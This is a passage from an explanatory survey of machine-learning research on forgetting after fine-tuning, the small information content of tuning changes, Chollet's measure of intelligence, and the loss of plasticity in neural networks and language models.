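and no other policy that always succeeds is closer to π₀ by this measure. If the untuned model is right a quarter of the time, the distance is 2 bits per problem. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, the distance is about 10. (The divergence in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting best, would be infinite here, because q rules out wrong answers that π₀ can give. Real tuned models never rule them out completely.)

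Again, the source of the training text mattered more than the use of rewards. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small image network on supervised labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

Not all later studies support KL divergence as the explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model tuned by reinforcement learning that kept more of its earlier skill than a supervised one, although its outputs had changed more. Using simplified, bell-shaped distributions, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning can forget less than reinforcement learning if the starting distribution has a single peak, but that reinforcement learning is more robust if there are several. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analysed a model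 with one peak for old behaviour and one for new. Supervised training on new data alone removed the old peak entirely, while reinforcement learning kept it, although the target in that analysis explicitly included the old behaviour.

KL divergence also differs from the description length of the change. KL divergence is measured in bits per answer, whereas the change has to be described only once. A single 16-bit number that makes every answer twice as long could cause a large divergence on every problem.

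### Does a small change mean a simple skill?

If the pretrained weights already make a behaviour possible, 208 bits may be enough to select it, just as a 20-bit catalogue number can identify any one of a million books, however long or difficult. The skill is then simple given the pretrained model, though it may be extremely complex given only random weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information that a model contains about a task as the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with the model. They could estimate only the complexity with the model, because nobody knows the shortest program that solves such tasks without it.

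Several results suggest that small changes to a pretrained model mostly draw on abilities it already has. A program of only 4,358 bits raised the GSM8K score of the pretrained Olmo3-32B from at most 29.6% to 72.2%. The shortest effective programs were usually prompts, which don't alter the weights. Llama models also needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They suggest that the knowledge may already be in the weights and that tuning changes the style, for example by making the model write longer solutions.

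Small changes don't capture the whole improvement, however. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 392 numbers gave 26.7% on AIME 2024, while full tuning gave 40.0%. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the GSM8K score stopped improving only when the programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached about 50 billion bits. This is an upper bound, because a much shorter program may exist, though no one has found one. The rest of the improvement may require information that the pretrained model lacks, or it may just be harder to find with so few adjustable numbers.

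A short change rules out the explanation that the model memorised the tuning problems during tuning, since 208 bits spread over the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K is less than 0.03 bits per problem. It doesn't rule out memorisation during pretraining, because a few bits could be enough to recover a solution the weights already contain.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a robot controller with 7 billion weights, but only to adjust how high the robot holds an object while carrying it, which is again a matter of style. A skill that the pretrained model lacks would be a better test, but reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards can't easily teach such a skill. If the model never succeeds, the rewards contain no information about how to change its weights. The skills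 that researchers can study this way are therefore mostly ones that the pretrained model already shows some of the time.

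## Generality: what a trained network can still learn

A network's generality can mean the range of tasks it performs now or the range it could learn from its present weights. An untrained network performs almost no task better than chance, but gradient descent may be able to teach it a great many. Training gives a network skills, but may also make it a better or worse starting point for learning the next task. AlphaZero's results don't show which, because Silver and colleagues trained a new network from random weights for each game instead of teaching shogi to the trained chess network.

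What a network can learn depends on its weights as well as its function. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two networks that output zero for every input. In the first, the last-layer weights are all zero, while in the second, the ReLU units are stuck at zero. Gradient descent can easily change the first network, because its hidden units still respond to the input, but it can hardly change the second, because the stuck units pass on no gradient.

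A claim about what a network could learn also needs a stated set of tasks. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two learning algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, not by how skilled it is. It distinguishes the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program", the fixed product of learning one task. For a game-playing network, the intelligent system is the training algorithm and its initial state, and the skill program is the trained network with its weights frozen.

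The initial state contains the system's priors, meaning the information relevant to a task that it has before training. With K for Kolmogorov complexity, the formula is

priors = [ K(S) − K(S | I₀) ] / K(S).

S is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill at the task. I₀ is the whole initial system, including the learning algorithm and the starting weights. If S takes 1,000 bits, or 900 with the help of I₀, the priors are 0.1. (Chollet's description in words gives the share that is still missing, 0.9 in this case. The formula fits the intended meaning better.)

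Random initial weights add almost nothing to the priors, however many bits they take to store, because they contain no information about the task. A pretrained model can have large priors. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the same subtraction, without dividing by K(S), to define the information that a model contains about a task.

Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training:

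experience = (1 / K(S)) · Σ [ K(S | Iₜ) − K(S | Iₜ, dataₜ) ],

where Iₜ is the system at step t and dataₜ is what it receives at that step. Data that are irrelevant, or that the system has already absorbed, add nothing. If the system learns slowly, the same information counts again each time it appears, so the total can exceed 1.

The last ingredient is the difficulty of generalising. Let B be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Then

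difficulty = K(S | B, I₀) / K(S),

which is zero if B already performs well enough on new situations. A task's contribution to the system's intelligence is

value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over the possible courses of training, where a course that fails to reach the required skill counts as zero. The value is a weight for how much the task matters. The final score is the average over all the tasks in a chosen scope.

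Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both have priors of 0.1. If one needs an experience of 0.4 and the other 2.4, their ratios of difficulty to priors plus experience are 0.5/0.5 = 1 and 0.5/2.5 = 0.2.

Chollet designed the measure partly in response to game-playing systems with vast amounts of practice. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play of the team video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet argues that unlimited practice can produce skill without generality. Given enough examples, a lookup table that repeats the stored response to the most similar past situation could master any video game, but it would not get better at handling anything new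 as it grew.

Taken literally, the formula also gives AlphaZero a low score. The initial system contains the rules of chess, which the tree search needs, and the formula sets no limit on running time. The shortest perfect player is then minimax, and most of its description is already in I₀. The low score therefore comes from high priors and a difficulty close to zero, while millions of games count as almost no experience. This puzzle led Finzi and colleagues to limit the observer's computing time. Chollet mentions computing time only as a possible addition to the definition.

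The definition has other problems. Chollet acknowledges that any practical test must approximate K. The scope of the tasks and their values are subjective choices, and Chollet recommends using tasks that matter to humans. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet does not present the definition as the only valid one.

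Its treatment of simplicity is also unusual. If the simplest program that fits the training situations also works on new ones, the task has zero difficulty and adds nothing to the score. But a preference for simple functions seems to explain much of why neural networks generalise. Chollet defends the definition with an example in which a learner labels points on a line. The learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true, while a longer program that copies the label of the nearest stored point succeeds. The example doesn't show that the simplest rule usually fails.

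### Testing plasticity

Researchers can measure what a network can still learn without computing K. They train a copy of a checkpoint on new targets for a fixed number of steps, then compare its error or learning speed with that of a fresh network or an earlier checkpoint. If the copy has higher error or learns more slowly, the network has lost plasticity. This differs from forgetting, which is a loss of performance on old tasks. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some studies measure error on the new training data and others measure error on unseen data, and a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

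Lyle and colleagues defined a network's target-fitting capacity as

C = E_f E_x [ ( g_θ′(x) − f(x) )² ],

where f is a target function drawn at random, g is the network, and θ′ is its list of weights after a fixed amount of training on f. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because C is an error.

One experiment trained networks to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network on 1,000 MNIST images. After this training, a new random network replaced the old one and training continued from the current weights, 30 times in all. Small networks got worse at fitting later targets. Networks with around a million weights got better, so their earlier training helped.

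They then tested checkpoints of three Atari-playing agents, including DQN. They trained each checkpoint for 50,000 steps to fit the outputs of a random network on stored game screens. In most games, later checkpoints fit these outputs modestly worse on average. Reinforcement learning may be especially prone to this problem because the targets keep changing as the agent improves. A penalty that kept some of the network's features close to their values at initialisation reduced the loss of capacity and improved scores in games where rewards are rare.

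*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) ran much longer sequences of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The pairs were random, so the tasks did not get harder on average. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, or worse.

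In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and keeping the old ones in the training data. At each step, they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The continuously trained network was more accurate until about 40 classes, but by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

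They also trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the environment never changed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

Dohare and colleagues pointed out that the learner at the start of a late task differs from the original learner only in its weights, so the initial distribution must have properties that make learning easy. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring some of these properties. It gives the least-used units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network has learned. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, replacing one unit in the last layer about every 200 updates was enough to prevent the decline. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases. *FIRE* (2026)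 lists several other methods that reset weights or hold them near their initial values.

### Plasticity in language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table of word vectors. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

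Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. For the two smallest this began right after the first cycle, and for an 83-million-weight model only after the seventh. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

T = 0.000013 · P^0.83,

where P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the fitted formula gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is about 90 times the compute-optimal amount. It is also an extrapolation from much smaller models, and some of those did not fit the curve well.

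The decline can also happen without abrupt changes of task. Three of the smaller models lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, although one with 27 million weights took longer to fall below its first result (475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion). *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise found the problem less serious when tasks change gradually. Dohare and colleagues had still seen a loss of plasticity in a slowly changing problem, but their networks had only five hidden units.

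Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related effect in a larger model. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than a version trained on 2.3 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues say this roughly agrees with their formula. But the cause may be different, because Springer and colleagues attribute the effect to weights becoming more sensitive to any modification, so tuning may damage old abilities instead of failing to teach new ones.

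### Effective rank and inactive units

Training a copy of every checkpoint is expensive, so researchers look for signs of lost plasticity inside the network. One is the variety of a layer's features. Run many inputs through the network and write the layer's values as a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the strength of the matrix's independent patterns. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pₖ, and the effective rank is

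exp( −Σ pₖ ln pₖ ).

For example, a layer might have two units and two inputs. If each unit responds with 1 to a different input and with 0 to the other, the singular values are 1 and 1, and the effective rank is 2. If both units respond with 1 to both inputs, the singular values are 2 and 0, and the effective rank is 1 because the second unit duplicates the first.

Dohare and colleagues also counted how many singular values it takes to exceed 99% of their sum, while Lyle and colleagues counted those above a fixed threshold, after adjusting for the number of inputs. The table compares the three measures for four units, with an arbitrary threshold of 0.05.

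| Singular values | Effective rank | Number needed to exceed 99% | Number above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 2.56 | 4 | 4 |
| 9.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the last row, all the features have shrunk almost to zero. Only the fixed threshold detects this, which is why Lyle and colleagues chose it. They saw such a collapse in agents playing games with rare rewards, where the network spends a long time learning to predict zero.

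The other common sign is the share of inactive units. A ReLU unit is "dead" if it outputs zero for every input. It then receives no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. A "dormant" unit has very low average activity, often defined as less than 1% of the average for its layer. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of MNIST, each with its pixels scrambled differently, and up to 25% of the units died. With the Adam optimiser, the figure levelled off at about 60%.

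Low rank and a large share of dead units often accompany a loss of plasticity, but neither predicts it reliably. In the scrambled-MNIST tests, networks trained with units randomly switched off lost more plasticity than ordinary ones, although their rank and share of dead units were similar. Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds a little noise, almost completely prevented the loss, despite giving a lower effective rank than ordinary training. Lyle and colleagues concluded that an agent needs a sufficiently high feature rank to make progress, but a high rank does not guarantee it.

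The language models gave equally mixed results. In the model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the units in one layer went dormant. But of the three models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined most closely, the one with 12 million weights lost the most plasticity, and its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning kept getting worse. Average weight size was no better as a guide, since it fell for a time in the largest of the three after that model's learning had begun to decline.

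A freshly initialised network is a useful control for these measures too. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), dead units became rarer as a network learned more image classes, partly because images from more classes are more likely to activate any given unit. Prakash and colleagues therefore compared the count with that of a network they had reset. They attribute lost plasticity to the curvature of the loss, reporting that when a network fails to learn a new task, most of the useful directions of curvature have already vanished at the start of that task, which makes gradient descent ineffective.

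*Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) tested how well several measures predict future learning, using a network with about 5.5 million weights and 3,000 ImageNet tasks like those of Dohare and colleagues. Cheng controlled for task number so that a shared trend could not produce a correlation. The remaining correlations with average accuracy on the next ten tasks were tiny: 0.073 for distance from initialisation, 0.046 for the norm of the weights and 0.034 for the share of dead units. The comparison did not include effective rank. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) found that effective rank put the training methods in the right order on Continual ImageNet, which is the same kind of task sequence.

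Cheng's measure did slightly better, at 0.089, but this still explains less than 1% of the variation. Some of the rest is unpredictable because certain pairs of objects are harder to tell apart. The measure estimates how much information about arbitrary labels the network could absorb in one small step of gradient descent. Cheng makes pictures of random shapes, draws a label for each from the network's own predictions, and calculates the gradient of the loss L without training on them. A step of size ε would lower the loss by about ε·‖∇L‖². Cheng proved that, for small steps, the average of this quantity is a lower bound on the "local redundancy", which measures how many different labellings are within the network's reach. The measure is therefore one of the few measures of plasticity that can be interpreted in bits.

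### SimBa: simplicity at initialisation and later performance

It may also be possible to judge an architecture before training it. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) turned the average Fourier frequency that Teney and colleagues had used for random networks into a simplicity score for reinforcement learning architectures. They drew 100 random initialisations of each architecture, evaluated each network on a grid of 90,000 inputs, and averaged 1/C, where C is the average frequency. A higher score means the untrained networks compute smoother functions.

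The SimBa architecture has residual connections and layer normalisation, and standardises its inputs using running averages. It scored higher than a plain multilayer network. It also earned much more reward on hard simulated tasks with humanoid and dog bodies. Enlarging the networks from 0.1 to 17 million weights improved SimBa's performance but made the plain network worse.

Across 12 architectures of about 4.5 million weights each, the correlation between the simplicity score and the reward was 0.54, below the 0.58 or so needed for significance at the 5% level with 12 points. Among the architectures with SimBa's input standardisation, the correlation was 0.79. Removing input standardisation raised the simplicity score but greatly reduced the reward, contrary to the overall pattern. Lee and colleagues suspect that the score doesn't capture the benefit of standardisation because the test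 inputs are spread evenly, unlike real observations.

The correlation does not show that simplicity caused the better performance. Eight of the 12 architectures were variants of SimBa, and the parts that make an untrained network smoother also make networks easier to train. SimBa also had fewer dormant units than the plain network and kept improving with up to 16 training updates per observation, without the periodic resets that other designs need. Its advantage may therefore come partly from plasticity. Lee and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the trained functions, so the score describes only the architecture's bias before training.

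### When a trained start is better

Earlier training often helps a network learn later tasks, although researchers who study plasticity look for harm from it. It helped the image network of Dohare and colleagues up to about 40 classes, and the largest networks of Lyle and colleagues even with random targets. Cheng trained networks to forecast readings from one electricity transformer station and then tuned them on another. Averaged over 120 seeds, the error was 0.194 for checkpoints chosen by local redundancy, 0.195 for those with the lowest validation loss, and 0.217 for networks trained from scratch. Pretrained language models have a far larger advantage over random weights when developers tune them on mathematics.

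In 2020 Ash and Adams found that networks starting from pretrained weights converged faster than freshly initialised ones but generalised worse, as *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* recounts.

The Vietnamese tests show both effects in the same models. Training on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, by more than 1.5% in the model with 314 million weights, and only later made it harder. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared each model with itself after the first cycle rather than with an untrained model, so a model that had lost plasticity by their measure could still learn Vietnamese faster than one with random weights. Plasticity may also have been falling for some time before the curve turned, with the model's growing knowledge of other languages making up for the loss.
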